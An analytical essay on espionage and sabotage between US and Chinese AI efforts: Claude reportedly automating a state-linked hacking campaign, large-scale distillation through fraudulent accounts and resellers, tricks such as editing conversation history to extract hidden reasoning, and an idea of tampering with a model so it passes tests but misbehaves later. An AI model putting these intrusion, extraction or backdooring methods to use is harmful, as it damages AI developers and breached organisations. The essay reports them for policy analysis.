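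If Anthropic is right, this is a clearer case of state espionage than Ding's. But nobody has tested the evidence in court, and the account comes from a company that also promotes its models as a defence against hackers. The announcement does not name the targets, so the campaign may have had nothing to do with AI research. A 2023 breach at OpenAI is more relevant to AI research. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says the intruder got into the company's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. The article does not link the breach to any state.

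The campaign matters here mainly because people did so little of the work. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of it, with human hackers making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude searched the victims' networks, looked for weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. AI Frontiers' objection to MAIM, that neither country has enough spies to cover all of its rival's laboratories, would be somewhat weaker if hackers could automate this much.

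Suppose it takes 100 working days to break into one laboratory and sort through what is there. If AI does 80–90% of the work, people need only 10 to 20 days. A team with 240 days to spend could cover two laboratories without AI, or between 12 and 24 with it. There are about a dozen American frontier laboratories, so automation on this scale could let the team cover all of them.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller gain. The 10–20% of the work left to people may include the hardest decisions. Most of the attempts failed, and if only one in ten succeeds, an intelligence service that tries a dozen laboratories once will get into about one. Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. An analyst trying to judge whether a rival was close to a breakthrough could mistake an invented secret for a real one and raise a false alarm.

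Automation also put the whole campaign at risk at once, because the hackers had rented their tool from Anthropic, an American company that could watch how they used it. Once Anthropic noticed them, it could trace the operation and warn the victims. Hackers could avoid this problem by running an openly published model on their own computers. Anthropic expects such attacks to become more effective, and by late 2026 attackers had models a year newer than the ones used in this campaign.

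Automation therefore helps a government watch many companies more than it helps it find many hidden sites. A hacker can try every laboratory with a known name and network, but someone first has to learn that a secret computer room exists. Spying on a room that is cut off from the internet would still require a human source.

### Copying models by asking them questions

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

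| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it wanted | Anthropic's grounds for blaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Account data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers, interpreting images | Account data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Account data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

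Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. If Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of very similar requests about the same narrow skill, which revealed the developers' activity.

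Spreading activity across many places hides those who collect information as well as those who do research. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a customer can reach the same American model through its developer or through several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of the traffic. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not show their questions to the model's developer. A campaign that would look suspicious as a whole can therefore look like normal business to each company.

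The evidence that someone collected Claude's answers on a large scale seems fairly good. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported similar activity without naming anyone. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with the Chinese firms, and outsiders cannot check the account data. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and uses its findings to argue for them.

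### Whether distillation is espionage

The developers in these campaigns asked Claude questions and kept the answers, as paying customers do. They did not need to break into Anthropic's network or steal Claude's weights. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes it as legal and common in other countries. Even CNAS, which considers these campaigns a serious threat to American security, lists them separately from industrial espionage.

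The argument for calling it espionage is that the developers were deceptive. They used false accounts, evaded a ban on Chinese customers, broke the terms of service, and in some cases tried to extract reasoning that American companies hide. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies are in an awkward position to complain, because artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

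For deterrence, what distillation lets a rival do matters more than its legal label. Distillation does not let a rival crash a training run or alter a model, and it reveals nothing about unreleased models, the ones a worried government would most want to know about. A victim may be angry about lost business, but it has no reason to treat distillation as preparation for an attack.

It is also hard to tell how much distillation helps. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of this would be "orders of magnitude" more than the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training R1, but a third would be only about 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek also accounted for far less than a third of the exchanges, at under 1%. If the exchanges were all of similar length,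 it collected only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than that one stage used.

CNAS accepts that nobody can measure the benefit of distillation directly. Doing so would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS infers that distillation must work because successful companies would not otherwise spend so much on it. The inference is reasonable, but a company will also pay for a modest gain if the price is low.

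Moonshot says that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from design changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. A government that believes this has less reason to fear Chinese progress. If Moonshot is telling the truth, the same belief could lead American intelligence to miss a warning, because officials would attribute a real discovery to copying.

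### Accusations and replies in 2026

In a White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, WYSU (2026) reported. The administration promised to help American companies counter the campaigns. A day earlier, a House of Representatives committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Semafor called the memo "a serious escalation", and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that it came a month before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

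Officials from the two countries then discussed distillation privately in Chengdu in July. People familiar with the talks told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that the American side warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. This was more conciliatory than anything Beijing said in public, although the account of the Chinese position comes from an American official.

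On 23 July, Bessent threatened sanctions. He wrote that covert distillation on an industrial scale could also put a company on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it.

The most detailed accusation followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, issued an advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop reports that Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 American models.

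Accusing China's leaders of knowing about the practice is a much weaker charge than accusing them of directing it. According to CyberScoop's summary of the advisory, they tacitly encourage the practice but do not order it. The three campaigns Anthropic found used similar methods, so CNAS suggests they may have been coordinated. But all three companies bought access from commercial resellers, so their methods may be similar only because they used the same kind of supplier. The documents that Reuters reviewed show that Beijing encourages manufacturers to use distillation to make AI cheaper, but this is a public industrial policy and does not prove that there was a secret operation.

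The Chinese government denied the charges the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation on AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington was harsher, describing the American complaints as a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry, according to CNN.

Despite the dispute, Trump and Xi held their summit in Washington later in September and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported. Such a channel would be most useful after an accident, for example if a spy crashed a training run by mistake. It would be less useful for distillation, because the officials in Chengdu seem to have disagreed more about whether the practice is wrong than about whether it happens.

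These reactions may also count against the argument, based on Buchanan's work, that victims fear intruders who could do damage more than those who only copy. The memo, the advisory and the threat of sanctions were all about distillation, which gives the copier no access to the victim's systems. Anthropic's report of a state-sponsored break-in did not lead to any of the three. Lost commercial advantage may therefore anger Washington more than the risk of sabotage does. The comparison is rough, because the break-in may not have affected AI developers and the government may have responded to it in secret.

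There is better evidence for a cycle of restriction and evasion. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI also saw distillers change their methods in response to its protections. According to VOA, Anthropic reported another effort by Moonshot and other developers seven months after it first exposed Moonshot. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes further safeguards that Anthropic added in October, including one that stops users from editing the history of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

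### Chinese accusations and precautions

China also accuses the United States of spying, though its best-known accusations are not about AI laboratories. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, said that the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center, which maintains the country's standard time. Like Anthropic's account data, this claim is hard for outsiders to check.

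The evidence for an older American operation is firmer. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the agency had broken into the networks of Huawei, then known mainly for telecommunications equipment. Huawei now designs the Ascend chips on which several Chinese developers hope to train their models, so American intelligence has even more reason to be interested in it. The public learned of the operation only through this leak, which illustrates how little American spying would otherwise appear in the record.

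Beijing has also tried to protect what its researchers know. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. Researchers who stay at home are harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit. They also talk less with American colleagues, who could learn from those conversations that a Chinese project is less advanced than they fear. The policy has a disadvantage for China too, because its researchers hear less about American work.

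### Chip controls alongside talks

By mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. Its next major step was to restrict computing power. On 16 November it announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. A rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, the second day of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi expected to meet again. At the same time, Bessent was describing the new AI dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings.

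The April memo, the September advisory and the November chip controls all came shortly before planned meetings between the two leaders. Washington may have wanted a stronger bargaining position, or officials may have wanted to put their complaints on record before the leaders made a deal. The timing could also be partly coincidental, since the two governments had planned three such meetings within seven months. Talks continued alongside the accusations. The dispute escalated commercially and diplomatically, but neither government appears to have treated the copying as a reason to consider force.

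The United States also had reason to tighten its chip controls even without distillation, because Chinese firms had been renting large numbers of advanced chips abroad, as ChinaTalk's estimates showed. The new rule applies to certain foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some operators already doing so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

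The effects could be large. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has already missed the expected November release of its GLM-5.5 model, and one source told Reuters that the rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would have a quicker effect because they interfere with refining existing models, while limits on computing would do more damage to the large training runs behind new ones.

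The rule could also change how much Washington knows about where Chinese developers do their computing. Data-centre operators asking for permission will probably have to tell American officials who their Chinese customers are, information that the largest American cloud companies refused to give ChinaTalk. If officials then turn down the requests, Chinese developers may move the work home, and officials would lose this source of information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on overseas sites. At home they would need more of Huawei's less efficient chips, and therefore bigger data centres. American officials might then see more buildings by satellite but know less about which company was using them.

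Successful curbs would also have a drawback. If they slow Chinese developers while American ones continue at the same speed, Beijing will have more reason to fear being left behind. Distillation had been one way for China to stay close without matching American chips, and Washington is trying to block that route at the same time.

### Whether anyone has tried sabotage

None of the Chinese or American operations described here damaged a rival's AI project. The memo and the advisory accuse Chinese companies of copying. The Cipher Brief's article discusses sabotage only as something China might do, for instance by tampering with a model so that it passes its tests but misbehaves later.

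The nearest thing to preparation for sabotage is the access that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, gained to American critical infrastructure in advance, according to CNAS. CISA and its partners warned in August 2025 about a wider Chinese campaign for long-term access to such networks. Data centres need electricity and water, so a group with access to their suppliers might be able to shut them down without breaking into an AI company. But the same access would be useful in a war over Taiwan or anything else, so it does not show that China intends to target AI projects.

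In the one well-known case of someone deliberately disrupting AI training, no government was involved. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with its model training. It said reports of the damage were exaggerated. The case shows that one insider with ordinary access can disrupt training at a large company, though ByteDance went on developing its models.

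A state could have done something similar without anyone finding out. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, the run stopped unexpectedly nearly eight times a day, mostly because of hardware problems. A saboteur who caused one more interruption each day would probably go unnoticed but would barely slow the run. More harmful sabotage would be harder to disguise as ordinary failures, so an operation that nobody has noticed is unlikely to have stopped a project. It also could not have deterred anyone, because the victim would not know it had been attacked.

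## Historical evidence: dispersed secret programmes and spying crises

Governments have not opened their files on AI espionage and may not for decades. Historians know much more about older secrets. For three weapons programmes that ran at many sites, they know roughly what foreign intelligence services learned, when, and from whom.

### The Manhattan Project

The United States developed the first atomic bombs at three purpose-built centres, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, with help from dozens of smaller laboratories and factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, and most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were enriching uranium. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, scientists rebelled against these restrictions, and Robert Oppenheimer insisted on holding weekly scientific meetings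 at Los Alamos despite them.

Soviet intelligence had at least three sources at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. Fuchs had already begun spying in Britain, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. Hall contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, and his information supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs supplied, according to a US Energy Department history.

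The three centres were more than a thousand kilometres apart, but distance did little to protect the bomb's design, because one laboratory put the whole design together. This weakens AI Frontiers' argument that neither country has enough spies to cover all of its rival's laboratories. Extra sites strain an intelligence service only if they hold knowledge that it cannot get elsewhere. Such knowledge is probably spread across a dozen competing AI firms, but probably not held at one company's tenth data centre.

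Groves's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to a declassified history described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). American agencies identified one spy, the chemist Clarence Hiskey, years before the public heard of Fuchs, but he was never punished for spying (Klehr and Haynes, *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*). Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered Soviet intelligence cables. By then the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence expected.

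Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack to preserve it, but this is weak evidence against their view because Washington did not know how quickly theft was shortening the monopoly.

A stolen bomb design was also much less useful than stolen model weights would be. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, whereas a country with enough chips could run a stolen model immediately. Groves could also impose the same rules on every site, while nobody has that authority over a dozen private AI companies.

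### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its own programme. The programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Some were workshops or garages, and others existed only as cover. Biopreparat sometimes gave the same problem to several institutes to see which had the best idea, so they competed with each other to some extent, as AI firms within a country do.

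Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they badly underestimated its size. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain during a visit to France. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied more details.

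If each of about 50 sites has only a 5% chance of discovery, the earlier formula for finding hidden sites gives a 92% chance of discovering at least one. But finding a laboratory would not have revealed much, because the institutes also did some real civilian research, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes as a cover for the military work. A commercial data centre gives a secret AI project similar cover.

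The Western response was mild, given that the Soviet Union had violated a major treaty for nearly two decades. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to admit inspectors, who toured four sites in 1991 and encountered denials and evasions. A preventive attack on a nuclear power would have been extraordinarily dangerous, and relations with Moscow were improving. Biological weapons also did not threaten to neutralise the West's nuclear deterrent, whereas some people expect superintelligence to do so. In the earlier formula, K was enormous and L was modest.

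Pasechnik was able to defect because he was allowed to travel. China's advice to leading AI researchers to avoid the United States therefore makes a similar revelation less likely. But Biopreparat could keep its best work secret without losing customers, an advantage AI companies lack. It also grew unnoticed for almost twenty years. An AI project cut off from outside ideas for that long would probably fall behind.

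### Iraq's enrichment programme

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that Iraqi officials later said the bombing led them to start enriching uranium in secret. This account was convenient for Iraq because it made the programme look defensive. If it is even partly true, an attack on a visible site led to a larger programme that was harder to detect, which is a warning for supporters of preventive sabotage.

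Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and had cost $5–10 billion by 1991. In Physics Today, they identify four main sites. Scientists did experiments at Tuwaitha, and engineers designed the bomb at Al Atheer. Tarmiya was meant to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and Ash Sharqat was a duplicate of it, so losing either plant would not have ended the programme.

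Foreign governments knew about Iraq's nuclear site at Tuwaitha, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected some of its work. But neither knew that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then largely abandoned them for enrichment, so few analysts expected another country to revive them. Iraq also bought the parts carefully enough to keep the work secret until after the 1991 Gulf War, according to *EMIS Procurement*, a case study of its purchases. Tracking chip sales could likewise miss a hidden AI project if its buyers are as careful.

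The first clue came from particles found on Western hostages whom Iraq had held near its nuclear sites and released in December 1990. The particles suggested that calutrons were running nearby, but officials did not consider this conclusive, according to *The high-stakes shell game Iraq has played with its clandestine nuclear*. In the spring of 1991, an Iraqi electrical engineer defected and described the programme in detail.

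Even inspectors with a United Nations mandate then had trouble uncovering Iraq's nuclear programme. On 19 April Iraq declared that it had no banned nuclear materials, and eight days later it admitted only to what the IAEA already knew about and to a peaceful research programme, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. In June Iraqi officials refused an inspection team access to sites, according to the IAEA (1992). In September The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that Iraq had removed machine tools from buildings to evade the inspectors. Iraq revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, defected in 1995, according to The Washington Institute.

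Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough uranium for a bomb, but it had produced very little. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* lists 640 grams enriched to an average of 7.2% at Tuwaitha and 685 grams enriched to 3% at Tarmiya. Together these contained less than 70 grams of uranium-235, and a bomb needs kilograms of that isotope. The forecast therefore depended on how quickly Iraq could have expanded Tarmiya. Similarly, an analyst who found a secret AI project could not tell from a large workforce and budget how close the project was to success.

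After missing one programme, American intelligence later wrongly concluded that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, which was partly why the United States invaded in 2003. One source for that belief was an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who invented a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. Earlier defectors had exposed both Biopreparat and the calutrons, so officials had good reason to listen to him. But the case shows that human sources can cause false alarms as well as reveal programmes that intelligence agencies have missed, and that a false alarm can contribute to a war.

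An AI project would leave fewer physical clues than Iraq's nuclear programme did. Enriched uranium sheds particles that a laboratory can identify on a visitor's clothes months later, but a training run leaves no such residue. Iraq also had to admit inspectors because it had just lost a war. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections on those terms.

These histories may exaggerate how well human sources work, because historians can only study secrets that came out. They would not know about a programme that a government hid successfully and then closed.

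### From the U-2 to reconnaissance satellites

Soviet spies at Los Alamos caused no crisis during the war because nobody caught them in time, but American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union did cause one when they were exposed. From 1956, the planes photographed the country from heights that Soviet fighters could not reach. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk. The US government said it was a weather plane that had strayed off course, until Nikita Khrushchev announced that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in custody. President Eisenhower then took responsibility for the flights but refused to apologise. Two weeks after the shootdown, a summit in Paris collapsed over the affair, and the two countries lost a chance to discuss Berlin and a ban on nuclear tests.

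In August 1960 the United States recovered its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. They showed far more territory than the planes had, but did not cause a similar crisis. Soviet diplomats initially objected to spying from space, but dropped the objection in 1963, after the Soviet Union had begun using its own spy satellites. In the arms agreements of 1972, both governments promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance.

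The photographs also corrected a dangerous mistake by American politicians, who had feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had reduced its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. This is one of the clearest cases of spying that calmed a rivalry, although the United States did not cancel its own missile programme in response.

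Several differences could explain why Moscow tolerated satellites but not planes. A satellite has no pilot to capture and does not enter a country's airspace. Both sides had satellites, and neither could easily shoot them down. A plane that crosses a border may also be carrying a bomb, whereas a satellite with a camera can only watch. In this last respect, a hacker inside an AI laboratory's network is more like the plane, because the access used for spying could also allow sabotage, as in Buchanan's dilemma.

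The United States and China already accept satellite photographs of their data centres. Accepting such photographs worked in the Cold War because they showed how many missiles the other side had, which was what each side most urgently needed to know. The most urgent question about AI is how far a rival's research has got, and photographs of data centres do not show this.

### How states have responded to cyberattacks

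Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, used a dataset of 272 major cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. The aim was espionage in 148 of them (54%), disruption in 89 (33%) and degrading the target's systems in 35 (13%). They conclude that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them", as Marks (2019) reports in *The Cybersecurity 202*.

When states did respond to incidents between 2000 and 2014, they usually responded to minor ones and stayed within one step of the original incident on a severity scale. Military responses were very rare. The United States used drones against Islamic State hackers in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas hackers in 2019. In both cases, the state that used force was already fighting a much weaker enemy.

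These figures are fairly reassuring about espionage but discouraging for MAIM. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that states made concessions after only 4.5% of the 266 incidents in one version of the dataset, and after 2.8% in a later, larger version. Spies don't usually want concessions, so their operations shouldn't be counted as failures. But even if all of the 12 or so concessions in the smaller version followed other kinds of operations, only about a tenth of those operations produced one. MAIM requires a threat of sabotage strong enough to make a state give up what it may regard as its most important technology.

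*Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) applies standard coding rules to incidents up to 2020, which makes its data better than a list of famous attacks. The dataset still leaves out operations that nobody discovered and responses that stayed secret. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure escalation. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) notes that they often use proxies such as the number or severity of incidents.

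The Atlantic Council adds that the record of restraint comes from everyday competition, and that no evidence shows it would hold in a military crisis. States may also have avoided retaliation by keeping their attacks small. War on the Rocks describes a mix of deterrence and unspoken bargaining that limits how far rivals are willing to go. If that is why escalation has been rare, the past twenty years are weak evidence of how a state would respond to an attack beyond those limits, such as one that destroyed its most advanced AI project.

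Past victims also rarely thought that an intrusion would decide the balance of power. A government that loses personnel files or suffers a blackout can recover and respond later. If its leaders believed that sabotage would leave a rival as the only country with superintelligence, they might think they would have no chance to do either.

### What people say they would support

Survey experiments can test more extreme attacks than any in the datasets. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe one in Good Authority. They asked almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, to read about an invented attack on critical infrastructure. They varied both the severity of the attack and whether it was a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear strike. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, the share willing to retaliate with airstrikes was:

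- 42% after a cyberattack;
- 55% after a conventional attack;
- 62% after a nuclear attack.

The method of attack therefore affected people's answers even when the consequences were the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack on that scale or found it less frightening without bombs.

They also infer that Americans would consider nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack excessive, so a threat of it would not be very credible. This counts against an example from Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite American hints of nuclear retaliation as deterrence that works without a precise limit. Foreign leaders may still doubt that public opinion would restrain a president after a cyberattack disabled the power grid.

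The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports another experiment, in which 800 people chose a response to an international crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% chose offensive options that would escalate the crisis.

Later studies disagree about how much the damage matters. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, find that Americans prefer to retaliate in kind and become more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increase. Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, finds high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Covertness, meaning how certainly and how soon people learned who was responsible, mattered most in her experiment. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) surveyed 2,025 Americans and found less support for retaliation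 when the culprit was less certain, although the effect depended on which country they suspected.

Covert sabotage of a training run would kill nobody, and investigators might need months to identify the culprit. These experiments suggest that the American public would not demand a violent response. The lack of public pressure would make escalation less likely after an attack but, like the slow responses in RAND's games, might also make an attack more tempting.

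The surveys are a poor guide to what leaders would do, particularly in Beijing. Officials see secret evidence, worry about appearing weak, and may have only hours to decide. The respondents also imagined attacks that are easy to understand, such as those on power stations, and did not have to judge whether a corrupted AI model had just lost their country its international standing.

### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

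Economists have measured the benefits of state-sponsored industrial espionage most directly in East Germany. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the country's security ministry, kept a database of what its informants sent, and by luck it survived the regime's collapse. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to compare the flow of stolen information from 1970 to 1989 with productivity in East and West German industries.

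They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East Germany had reached 35% of the West German level, it would have reached about 30% without espionage. Productivity here means how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

Glitz and Meyersson (2017), an earlier version of the study, explains the method in detail. The database contained 189,725 items, each with keywords such as "microelectronics". The economists used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries, then tested whether industries that received more items caught up faster over the next three years. They did. But the Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, so the economists also looked at productive informants who stopped reporting, many of them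 probably because they had retired or changed jobs. Using these interruptions, they found an even larger benefit from espionage.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. The 2017 version estimated that the productivity gap, which was 189% in 1989, would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. By a rough calculation, the East-to-West productivity ratio would then have been about 2% lower, rather than 13.3% lower.

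Most of what the spies collected was of little use. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it graded as "very valuable", but those items produced most of the gains. The department that collected scientific and technical information had about 260 full-time staff in 1988, and the Stasi received more than 8,600 items in an average year. A fairly small office could therefore gather information from a large and varied economy, as long as it had enough informants. This is further reason to doubt that having many AI firms would stop a determined intelligence service. However, the Stasi had the advantage that its agents shared a language with their targets and, before the Berlin Wall went up, could often pass as ordinary migrants.

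Espionage helped East Germany most in industries where its technology was already close to the West's. Engineers in those industries probably had the knowledge and equipment to use what they received. Chinese AI developers are much closer to the American frontier than most East German industries were to West Germany's, so by this reasoning they could gain more from each secret.

Espionage brought benefits but crowded out domestic research, as the published version confirms. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. According to OODA Loop, Meyersson told a reporter that espionage was "a way to keep up" rather than a strategy for leading the world. By the 1980s East Germany was struggling to develop an advanced memory chip that required far more investment than its earlier copies.

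That finding resembles Scott Bessent's claim that Chinese developers who distil American models can never get ahead. But East German firms worked in a planned economy under a trade embargo, and their managers had little to gain from original inventions. Chinese AI developers compete fiercely with one another, and DeepSeek published new methods of its own during the period when American agencies accuse it of distillation. Such a firm can spend the time it saves by copying on research. East German engineers also might have needed years to turn a stolen design into a working factory, while an AI developer can start training on another model's answers the day it collects them.
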